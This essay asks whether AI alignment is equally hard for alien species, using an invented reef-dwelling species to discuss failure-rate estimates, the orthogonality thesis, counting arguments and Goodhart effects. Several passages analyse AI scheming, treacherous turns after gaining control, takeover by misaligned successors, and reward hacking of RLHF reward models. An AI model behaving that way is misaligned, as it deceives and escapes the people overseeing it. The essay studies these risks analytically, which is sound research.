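# Whether AI alignment is equally hard for every technological species

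## The question and the answers on record

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue goals that its makers would accept on reflection. Nearly everyone who works on it has human makers in mind. But if intelligent life exists elsewhere, some species may build machines smarter than themselves and face an alignment task of their own. Astronomers and AI researchers have discussed, mostly in passing, whether that task would be as hard for them as it is for humans, and very few have given a numerical estimate.

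Earth's civilization is the only one anyone has observed building AI, and it has not finished. Informed people there disagree about how hard alignment is. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 Transformer article, reports that one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. Another, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's own view is that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Dalrymple's estimate for the one known case fell by a factor of at least five, so any estimate for civilizations nobody has observed must be even less certain.

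A *technological species* is a species, on Earth or elsewhere, able to build advanced AI, and a *civilization* is such a species together with its institutions. *Superintelligent AI* is AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for controlling the future. Because the comparison is with its makers, a superintelligent AI built by a species less intelligent than humans might not outclass humans. A *misaligned successor* is an AI that takes lasting control from its makers and pursues goals they would reject. The *failure rate* is the share of civilizations building superintelligent AI that end with a misaligned successor.

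The Oru are an invented species that lives on the reefs of an ocean planet. Each Oru breeds once, late in life, and they care most that every brood hatches on the reef where its ancestors hatched. They deliberately leave weak hatchlings to predators. Acid water is killing the reefs, so Oru engineers build a machine to manage the ocean and improve it over decades until it is far more intelligent than they are. If the machine tends the reefs as the Oru would want after thinking it over, it is aligned, even though the fate of the hatchlings would horrify many humans. If it takes control of the ocean and covers the seabed with identical artificial reefs, stocked with eggs that never hatch, while the last Oru die out, it is a misaligned successor.

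Alignment in this sense is always relative to the makers. Finnveden uses the term the same way in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He calls AI "misaligned" only if its values differ greatly from what the evolved species that first made it intended, and he counts a distant species' AI as aligned if that species succeeded in giving it the values it meant to, however strange those values look from Earth. An AI can also be aligned by luck, as the ocean machine would be if it turned out to have goals the Oru liked without anyone having worked to bring that about.

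### Three meanings of "universal"

Someone who calls the alignment problem universal may mean that every builder of AI faces it, that every builder finds it hard, or that most builders fail to solve it. The Oru show why these claims, which are easy to confuse, should be kept separate.

The Oru face the problem as long as building a very capable machine doesn't guarantee that it will care about reefs. They could meet this modest condition and still find the problem easy. Perhaps their engineers can read a machine's goals from its parts, as a person reads the setting of a thermostat, and change them as easily. The ocean machine might have ended up with the wrong goals, but engineers could prevent that in an afternoon.

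If the Oru's machines did not have readable goals, and alignment were hard for every species that built such machines, most species might still succeed. Reaching orbit is hard for any species on a planet with strong gravity, because the physics of rockets is the same everywhere, but we can't infer from that alone how many species get there. The Oru might study small machines for four centuries before switching on a large one, while a less patient civilization with the same problem might spend four years.

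A high failure rate also does not prove that the problem is hard. If most builders skip a simple check because a rival is about to switch on its system first, they fail because of the race, not because the check was difficult.

These claims also need different kinds of evidence. An argument about the nature of intelligence could in principle establish that every species that builds AI faces the alignment problem, without any observations of other species. Showing that the problem is hard for all of them would require knowing which obstacles come from mathematics or optimization itself and which come from the way humans happen to build AI. The claim that most of them fail depends on what kinds of species exist and what they do, and humans have observed no technological civilization other than their own.

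"Equally hard" is a stronger claim than "hard for everyone". It means that the Oru and humans, with their existing abilities and institutions, would need about the same effort for the same odds of success. Someone can reject that claim and still think that part of the difficulty is the same for every species, while the rest depends on a species' talents, its rivalries and the kind of AI it builds first. The person who made the best-known guess at the failure rate holds roughly this view.

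### Soares: one third

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022 he guessed, "wildly" in his own word, that one third of technologically advanced aliens accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

The number comes from a side argument about what would become of humanity if it somehow never built superintelligent AI. Soares expected, at odds of four to one, that an alien species or an alien-built AI would eventually overpower humanity. How bad that would be depends on which of the two it was, so he needed a rough idea of how often aliens keep control of the AI they build.

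He admits that he has little argument for the figure beyond a general sense that the problem is "hard but not that hard". He also guesses that a fair number of species are smarter than humans, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated by the time they reach humanity's level of technology (a hive mind, for instance, would have less need to rush). Any one of these advantages might be enough, and every species has a strong interest in getting alignment right. He doesn't discuss species that may be duller or more quarrelsome than humans at the same stage, and he gives no reason to think that there are fewer of them than of the advantaged ones.

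Soares writes in a footnote that he would have been inclined to go lower than one third if the one evolved species anyone has seen did not look "dead-set on destroying itself". He is much gloomier about humanity than about other species. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes him as telling people that AI will kill their children with a probability above 90%. Together, the two figures suggest that humanity is unusually badly placed to build AI safely, whereas Maxime Riché, who also writes about alien civilizations, starts from the view that Earth is typical. Soares can consistently hold both numbers only if he has grounds for thinking that humans are worse at alignment than most species, and his grounds are the guesses just described.

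He also warns that all the probabilities in the discussion are "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and he expects he would find some of them inconsistent if he thought longer.

The one-third figure can be checked against his other numbers. For a humanity that never builds superintelligent AI, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens overpower it, a 30% chance that misaligned alien-built AI does so, and a 20% chance that humans keep their part of the universe. Given that something does overpower humanity, the chance that it is a misaligned AI is

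30 / (50 + 30) = 3/8 = 37.5%,

which is a little above one third. Rounding can explain the whole gap. A share of exactly one third would split the 80 points into about 53 and 27, and to the nearest ten those are 50 and 30.

A second reason the two fractions need not match is that they are shares of different groups. One third is a share of all technologically advanced species, while three eighths is a share of arrivals, and a species that never builds superintelligent AI is unlikely to arrive. Suppose that, of nine advanced species, three lose control to a misaligned AI, five align theirs, and one never builds any. Three in nine have then destroyed themselves, but three in eight of the possible arrivals are misaligned AIs. The failure rate among species that build superintelligent AI is also three eighths. If misaligned AIs also spread faster than aligned ones, their share of arrivals would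 rise further with no change in the failure rate.

The original guess should not be treated as this precise. Soares's view is roughly that builders in general face a serious problem and that failure is common among civilizations, but that most of them avoid it.

### Garrett: almost all

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at Jodrell Bank in England, came to the subject from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which has found no sign of anyone in decades of looking. Some explanations propose a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life from reaching the stage at which astronomers could notice it. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Garrett examines the hypothesis that AI is that barrier and suggests that almost all technical civilizations collapse within about 100 to 200 years.

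Garrett assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way, and that each develops AI and then superintelligent AI early in its technical history. He also expects AI to advance much faster than the settlement of other planets everywhere, as he sees it doing on Earth. This matters because a species spread over several worlds could lose one to an AI disaster and learn from the loss, while a species on a single planet would have no other world to fall back on. He writes that superintelligence on Earth might be a few decades off, while a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere may take many decades or even centuries. His estimated lifetime of 100 to 200 years therefore applies Earth's projected timetable to every technical civilization.

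He then puts that lifetime into the Drake equation, a standard way of estimating how many civilizations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by a string of further factors (how many stars have planets, how many suitable planets give rise to life, and so on) and finally by *L*, the number of years for which a civilization keeps transmitting. Garrett takes the astronomical factors to multiply to about 0.1. For the chances that life, intelligence and technology arise he adopts another 0.1, which he calls optimistic. That leaves

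*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01 *L*,

and with *L* between 100 and 200 years, *N* comes to one or two. Existing surveys would very probably miss so small a number.

The absence of signals from other civilizations is weak evidence that AI cuts civilizations short. Garrett himself notes that biologists put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If that factor were a thousand times lower, civilizations that transmit for 100,000 years would be as scarce as his short-lived ones. The galaxy could then seem just as silent even if no civilization had ever had serious trouble with AI.

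Garrett's estimate also covers AI calamities of every kind, so it is not a failure rate for alignment. In some, which come before superintelligence, rival groups turn AI into weapons, machines make military decisions faster than anyone can check, and a crisis escalates into nuclear war. In others, a superintelligent AI with its own goals finds its makers a nuisance and eliminates them, for instance with an engineered virus. Only the second kind produces a misaligned successor, and Garrett does not say how much of his estimate comes from each.

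That division matters because a misaligned successor would survive its makers and might well travel, so it poorly explains why we see no sign of other civilizations. Rees and Livio suggested in 2024 that AI may have no drive to expand, which would account for its absence. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators is unlikely to lack all ambition afterwards, and that machines could colonize the galaxy more easily than organisms could. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that the danger Garrett describes is real, but questions why a civilization that survived it and had self-running industry would not send out at least a few quiet probes. Garrett grants part of this. He says that a post-biological civilization would be especially well adapted to space, and he describes calamities that destroy the machines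 along with their makers. So far as AI does explain the silence, then, it must do so mainly through wars and accidents that leave nothing behind.

His wording also varies in strength. In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, he asks whether AI stops "most life" from becoming space-faring, which is milder than "almost all".

Soares and Garrett therefore disagree less about alignment than their figures of one third and almost all suggest. If a third of a galaxy's civilizations lost control to misaligned AI and nearly all the others perished in AI-driven wars, Soares would be right about misalignment and Garrett about collapse. Their main disagreement is over how many civilizations survive with their AI under control and spread across space. Soares expects a good many to do so, and Garrett expects hardly any.

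### Why anyone wants the number

People who ask about the failure rate mostly want to know who will control the rest of the cosmos. Soares thinks that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, and that a space-faring Earth would one day reach territory held by other powers. Whether those powers are evolved beings or runaway machines depends on how often alignment fails. Soares would much prefer evolved beings, because he thinks their values are more likely to overlap with human ones. The rate also matters for acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot interact at all. Each agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* explains the idea with a near-copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although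 both do better if neither does. The near-copy is more likely to cooperate if one cooperates oneself, but this link weakens as the two agents become less alike. Finnveden argues in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* that evolved aliens probably resemble humans more closely than misaligned AIs do, both in their minds and in the decisions they face, so a low failure rate would leave humans with more plausible partners. Matolcsi proposes a specific bargain, in which a civilization that solved alignment would run convincing simulations of worlds on the brink of advanced AI and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that took over but spared its makers. An AI seizing a real world could not tell whether it was in such a simulation. If it valued every planet equally, giving up one planet for a chance at ten would be worthwhile as soon as it thought the probability of being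 simulated was above one in eleven. If fewer civilizations succeed at alignment, fewer can run the simulations, and that probability is harder to reach.

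## Whether intelligence determines goals

Many AI safety researchers accept the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. These researchers therefore think a machine won't come to want what its makers want just because it is intelligent enough. If it did, no species would have to work on alignment. The Oru could make their ocean machine as clever as possible and trust it to care about the reefs.

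The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent, and claims that an agent could in principle exist at nearly every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are sensible. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

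The claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals so complex that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material.

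### Possible minds and likely minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer humans a million dollars for every paperclip. Humans would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and they would keep eating while they worked. According to the weak form, some possible agent would do the same work unpaid because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or confused about itself, and could be at least as good at making paperclips as anyone hired to make them.

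The strong form would be false if a machine that valued paperclips for their own sake had to be slightly less intelligent, so as not to notice that they are pointless, while a machine hired to make them could be as intelligent as its employers liked. Strange goals would then be possible but would limit a machine's intelligence, and a species that simply built the most capable machine it could would tend to get one with sensible goals. If the strong form is true, no species can rely on greater capability to produce sensible goals.

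Neither form implies that strange goals are likely. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't even imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent AI a goal of one's choice. He says in the same paper that a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the claim about possibility and then substitute a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the arguments show.

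### An argument that mentions no species

The argument for the thesis starts from the idea that an intelligent agent predicts the results of its actions and finds actions that lead to a given result. Both tasks involve questions of fact, whose answers don't depend on why anyone asks. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a matter of fact, just like whether the sun is shining. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal, only needs to answer questions of this kind.

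A machine must also be able to act on the answers, whatever its goal. This can be shown mathematically in one idealized case. AIXI is a formal description of the best possible agent for maximizing a reward signal, and the signal can stand for any measurable goal. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Armstrong extends the argument to real machines by imagining that an ideal agent of this kind, with any goal, tries to design the best machine for that goal that could actually exist. If the thesis were false for some goal, even this designer would have to fail. Some designs do suit only some goals. Yudkowsky mentions a computable relative of AIXI that can have goals only about what it senses, and that would be hard to adapt to a goal about diamonds in the outside world. This is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that each goal has some design that suits it.

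Finally, the agent has to keep its goal. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and he can foresee what he would do after taking it. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would likewise refuse to have that goal replaced with a nobler one, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

None of these premises involves brains, language, evolution or Earth. An Oru philosopher could give the same argument with artificial reefs in place of paperclips, and if it is sound for one builder, it is sound for all of them. Armstrong makes this explicit when he lists what anyone who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that there is a goal no efficient real machine could pursue. They must also believe that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build such a machine,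 that it would fail to achieve the goal even if it adopted it as its own, and that the same is true of any alien society. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, but he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that humans could build. For those AIs, he argues only that high intelligence constrains goals very little.

Bostrom thinks an alien might well care about food, injury and offspring, as humans do, because it too would have evolved. A machine need not care about any of these, no matter who builds it.

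### The time machine

Soares uses a thought experiment to show how little thinking a powerful optimizer needs. A machine outputs a random sequence of actions. If a chosen outcome follows, history goes on. If not, the machine resets time and tries another random sequence. If its owner chooses a universe full of paperclips, the machine will keep resetting until some sequence happens to produce paperclip factories and defences that keep them running. To anyone living in that history, the machine would look like a ruthless strategist that had foreseen every obstacle, although it never planned or learned anything.

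Soares uses the example to show that a machine can have great power over the future without being conscious. The example also supports the orthogonality thesis, because the owner can set the machine to pursue any outcome it can detect. The owner could choose living reefs as easily as paperclips, and the machine contains no reasoning that could lead it from one goal to the other.

But nobody could build the time machine, and all its power comes from unlimited retries. A real machine has to find good actions while ignoring nearly all the others. Someone could accept everything Soares says about the time machine and still believe that the shortcuts a real mind needs bring values with them.

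In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. In his account, a machine that judged every step only by how many paperclips it produced would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust and everything else that might get in its way, as well as how its remedies interact (metal beams keep out termites, but they rust). No physically possible computer could do all this. Animals cope because evolution has given them many separate preferences that rule out most options in advance, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them. Heylighen thinks that language models pick up similar filters by learning to predict human text, absorbing values along with facts. In his view, a language model asked to maximize paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because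 nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

Real minds do need shortcuts to pick out what is relevant, but those shortcuts need not give them good goals. The humans in Yudkowsky's story have all the filters that evolution gave them, and they could still devote themselves to paperclips. Armstrong points out that human brains have produced both saints and serial killers. If language models absorb human values, they do so because humans wrote their training text. A model trained on Oru writings would presumably learn that weak hatchlings should go to the predators. Heylighen may have found an advantage of one way of building AI, but that advantage comes from the training material, not from intelligence itself.

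### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on one reading but deny that it supports the usual case for fearing superintelligent AI. That case assumes that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. To escape control, an AI would need general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal without questioning it.

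Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. According to the people who worry about AI, this program could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. Yet it supposedly could not come to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of robbing a bank would be unable to think about ethics.

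*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) argues that greater intelligence wouldn't make a program built to win at Go change its goal. The program can consider any thought that humans can, but it needn't accept every thought it considers, and more intelligence makes it less likely to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", the program will correctly deny that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program may agree that killing everyone is worse but have no reason to care.

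Häggström allows that such an AI might change its final goal if doing so serves the old one. In his example, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer. It offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to smash the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across if not. The maximizer works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

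Müller and Cannon rely heavily on the fact that humans reflect on their goals and revise them. This shows that some general intelligences do so, but the thesis requires only that others could exist that don't. Their point is a stronger objection to the assumption that real AIs will hold their goals as firmly as the paperclip maximizer does. Müller and Cannon also grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so builders would still face risks even if the argument is right. Yudkowsky argues that refusing to call a paperclip maximizer intelligent does nothing to reduce its power.

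### Moral facts that motivate

In his reply, Häggström assumes that nothing is better or worse independently of someone's goals. If that is wrong, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover what is truly good and act on it. He points out that this could happen only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical, but he admits that if all three held, most of his reasoning would fail, because it depends on an agent being able to have a stable final goal.

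Bostrom thinks that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might plan superbly but lack a faculty needed to understand moral truth fully. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief, as in Soares's time machine, which a moral truth could not influence. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the implications of moral internalism, the view that ties moral judgement to motivation. In Yudkowsky's account of the modern version, people who call an act right are claiming, among other things, that it motivates *them*. That would not give a paperclip maximizer, which makes no moral judgements, any reason to stop making paperclips.

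Even if the objection succeeded, alignment would not necessarily be automatic. Suppose that every superintelligent AI converged on the one true morality, and that this morality forbids leaving weak hatchlings to predators. The ocean machine might then take control of the reefs to protect the hatchlings. Whether it was aligned would depend on whether the Oru, on reflection, would come to agree with it. Humans might fare worse under a possibility Häggström discusses, that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A machine that obeyed this morality would have reason to turn human brains into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

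### From possible to likely

People often try to predict what AI will be like by counting the goals it might have. Very few of those goals are friendly to its makers, they argue, so unless something favours the friendly ones, the AI will probably have some other goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses similar reasoning to conclude only that, if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before deploying a new AI that it won't seek power.

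Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject counting arguments altogether. They respond to the argument that AIs will probably become schemers, which pretend to share their makers' goals until they can escape control, because so many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme. They answer with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. Neural networks trained on 992 examples of adding numbers of up to four digits generalize to new problems. Yet there are 100 million possible problems, and an astronomical number of functions fit the 992 examples perfectly while giving arbitrary answers to the rest. A function picked at random from these would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 tries, so by counting functions one would wrongly conclude that the trained network will almost always get new problems wrong.

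Bad networks are also possible. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Many had internal settings close to those of good networks. Ordinary training nevertheless produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

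Counting arguments go wrong by treating every possibility as equally probable. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Like "a random line", "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to pick it.

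In the discussions under both pieces, some defenders of counting replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable weighting, including one that favours simple goals. Others replied that the comparison with addition fails because a network that can't add gives wrong answers, whereas a schemer would give right answers on purpose whatever its goal was. Good behaviour in training would therefore reveal much less about goals than correct sums reveal about arithmetic. The difference is real, but it matters only once an AI can plan such a deception, and it doesn't settle which goals training tends to produce.

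The 2026 post takes a middle position in its comments, which is that counting possible minds provides some evidence, but the process that selects the AI matters more. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. Similarly, the share of possible minds that would be friendly to the Oru does not determine how often civilizations like theirs build one. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate depends partly on how neural networks learn, so it should not reassure a species that builds its AI in some other way.

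### Failures in a common direction

Selection could also make alignment failures resemble one another. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft about norms that advanced beings across the cosmos might share, suggests that almost all the alignment failures that actually happen, in every civilization, might produce AIs misaligned "in the same direction". Bostrom presents this only as a possibility because, he says, nobody yet understands the mechanisms well.

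The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule out different species building AIs with similar goals, because countless goals can be possible even if real methods of building AI lead to only a few of them. Suppose that every species trains its machines with rewards, and that a flaw in this method tends to leave them caring only about the reward signal. A machine built by humans and one built by another species would then want the same kind of thing, even though their makers had tried to give them very different goals. Similar behaviour alone would be weak evidence of similar goals. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, so two misaligned AIs could act alike for a long time while wanting different things.

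Yudkowsky reports a related idea from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who gives it significant probability but doesn't consider it the most likely case. The idea is that powerful AIs may be able to keep only certain goals as they examine and retrain themselves, such as goals about their own sense data, and that friendly goals are not among them. Unlike a flaw in training, this would contradict the strong form of the thesis, since some goals would be harder to keep than others. Häggström describes a range of such possibilities, in which an AI's goal shifts over time until it reaches a stable one, of which there may be many, a few, or only one. If there were only a few stable goals, and they were the same everywhere, alignment would be easier for a species whose values happened to be close to one of them.

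A common direction would not determine how many civilizations fail that way, which could be one in a hundred or ninety-nine. The orthogonality thesis doesn't determine the failure rate either. It implies that neither the Oru nor any other builder can rely on a machine's intelligence to give it the right goals, but as Yudkowsky points out, it also implies that a superintelligent AI with kind goals is possible. The thesis is consistent with Soares's guess that a third of civilizations fail, but also with nearly all or almost none failing.

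## What happens when a proxy is optimized

If intelligence does not give a machine the right goal, its builders have to. They can rarely specify the goal itself, so they usually give the machine a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a count of live coral in place of healthy reefs. A proxy can track the goal closely while nobody is trying to raise it, then stop tracking the goal once a machine does. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed something like this in British monetary policy in 1975. Researchers now call it a *Goodhart effect* when optimizing a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal.

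Much of the theory of Goodhart effects is mathematics, which is the same for the Oru as for humans. But the theorems hold only under certain conditions, and whether a species meets them is an empirical question.

### Four effects

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four Goodhart effects, which often occur together.

The *regressional* effect comes from noise. Selecting for a high score also selects for any error in the score. If the Oru count the coral on a thousand reefs and study the one with the highest count, that reef is probably healthy, but its count is probably too high.

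In the *extremal* effect, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. On every reef the Oru have seen, eggs hatch better in warmer water. A machine tasked with warming the water heats it beyond the temperature of the warmest reef on record and kills the eggs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

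The *causal* effect occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, cleaner fish gather on healthy reefs, so a machine that uses their number as a proxy for reef health might stock dying reefs with them, but the coral would keep dying.

The *adversarial* effect requires another agent with its own goals. Suppose the Oru plan to give control of the whole ocean to whichever machine does best on a trial reef. A machine with other goals for the ocean has a reason to tend the trial reef perfectly until it gets control. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post by Garrabrant, gives this kind of treacherous turn by a superintelligent AI as an example of the effect.

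Garrabrant considers the regressional effect the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. It is the only one with a simple general formula.

### The price of a noisy proxy

Write *U* for an option's proxy score, *V* for its true value and *X* for the error, so that *U* = *V* + *X*. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. To find the expected true value of an option with a known score, look for a number *b* that leaves the remainder *V* − *bU* uncorrelated with *U*. That requires

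cov(*V*, *U*) = *b* × var(*U*).

Because the error is independent of the true value, cov(*V*, *U*) equals var(*V*), and var(*U*) equals var(*V*) + var(*X*). With normal distributions like these, uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Hence

E[*V* | *U*] = *U* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)).

The Tesk, another invented species, have much cruder measurements than the Oru. For both species, the true value of the available options has variance 1, but the measurement error has variance 1 for the Oru and 9 for the Tesk. Each species picks an option that scores four standard deviations above average on its own proxy. The Oru's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so their option scores 5.66, and its expected true value is half of that, 2.83. The Tesk's scores have a standard deviation of √10, so their option scores 12.65, but its expected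 true value is only a tenth of that, 1.26, which is less than half the expected true value of the Oru's option.

Searching harder is a poor remedy. An option four standard deviations above the mean appears about once in 32,000 tries. To expect 2.83, the Tesk would need an option almost nine standard deviations above the mean, which appears about once in five billion billion tries.

Still, neither species harms itself. The expected true value always rises with the score, so the highest-scoring option remains the best choice. A species that knows the size of its error can use the formula to correct its expectations.

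This reassurance depends on the error being independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study errors that are correlated with the true value. If their covariance is *c*, the fraction in the formula becomes (var(*V*) + *c*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*) + 2*c*). They show that true value keeps rising under selection as long as it varies more than the error does, but that among options with very high scores, the score is almost useless for telling which are better.

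The Tesk don't meet that condition. Suppose that whatever makes their proxy read too high also tends to damage what they want, as a dye might make coral look alive while poisoning it. If *c* is −2, the fraction is −1/6 and the option four standard deviations up has an expected true value of −1.63, so the Tesk would do better to choose at random.

### Very large errors

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for any *x* above 1, while the true value is still normal with variance 1. Among a million options, one will typically have an error of 100 or more, whereas a true value of 10 or more occurs in only about one of every 10²³ options. So if an option scores 100, almost all of its score is error, and its expected true value is about 0.04. If it scores 1,000, its expected true value is about 0.004.

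An error like this is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an error that is independent of the true value, has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense) and has a much heavier tail than the true value does. They prove that as the required score rises, the expected true value of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options, so strong selection gains nothing. They also prove that strong enough selection yields as much true value as one likes if the error is independent, its tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit.

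Developers on Earth often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score well on this proxy. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, developers add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its original behaviour. They measure this change by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the old and new behaviour are identical. Researchers wanted to know whether this common safeguard works.

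If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, this penalty can fail completely. A model could keep its old behaviour almost all the time but, once in 100,000 answers, write something that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average reward would rise by 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that there are always such models with arbitrarily high reward, arbitrarily small divergence, and no more true value than before. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They do not show that training would find such a model.

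When they tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of pieces of text, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But light tails guarantee good results only if the error is also independent, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. They describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad options and noisy only for mediocre ones. Its error is light-tailed and averages zero everywhere. Under strong selection the mediocre options still win, because only they can get lucky. (The paper puts the limiting true value at zero. It is in fact the value of the best of the mediocre options, but the gain still stops there.)

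Selecting on a proxy can also be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where overoptimizing is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful, and prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong law in which large errors go with low true values. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter, and as the required score keeps rising, the expected true value approaches the lowest level possible. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), summarizing these results, notes that optimization stays useful when the true value has a heavier tail than the error.

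### Leaving something out

A proxy can be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something its makers care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how harmful such an omission can be. In their model, the builder values several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but raising one leaves less room for the others. The machine's proxy covers only some of these features, and the machine keeps changing the world to bring its proxy score closer to the highest attainable.

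Suppose the Oru have two units of clean water to divide between coral and hatching pools, and the value of each use is the natural logarithm of the amount it receives. At the start the coral has half a unit, the pools have one, and half a unit is idle, so the total value is ln 0.5 + ln 1 = −0.69. The Oru tell a machine to maximize the coral's value. It first gives the coral the idle water, which raises the total to 0. Then it starts moving water from the pools to the coral. When the pools are down to 0.1 units the total is −1.66, and at 0.01 it is −3.92. The coral's contribution can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the loss from the pools has no limit.

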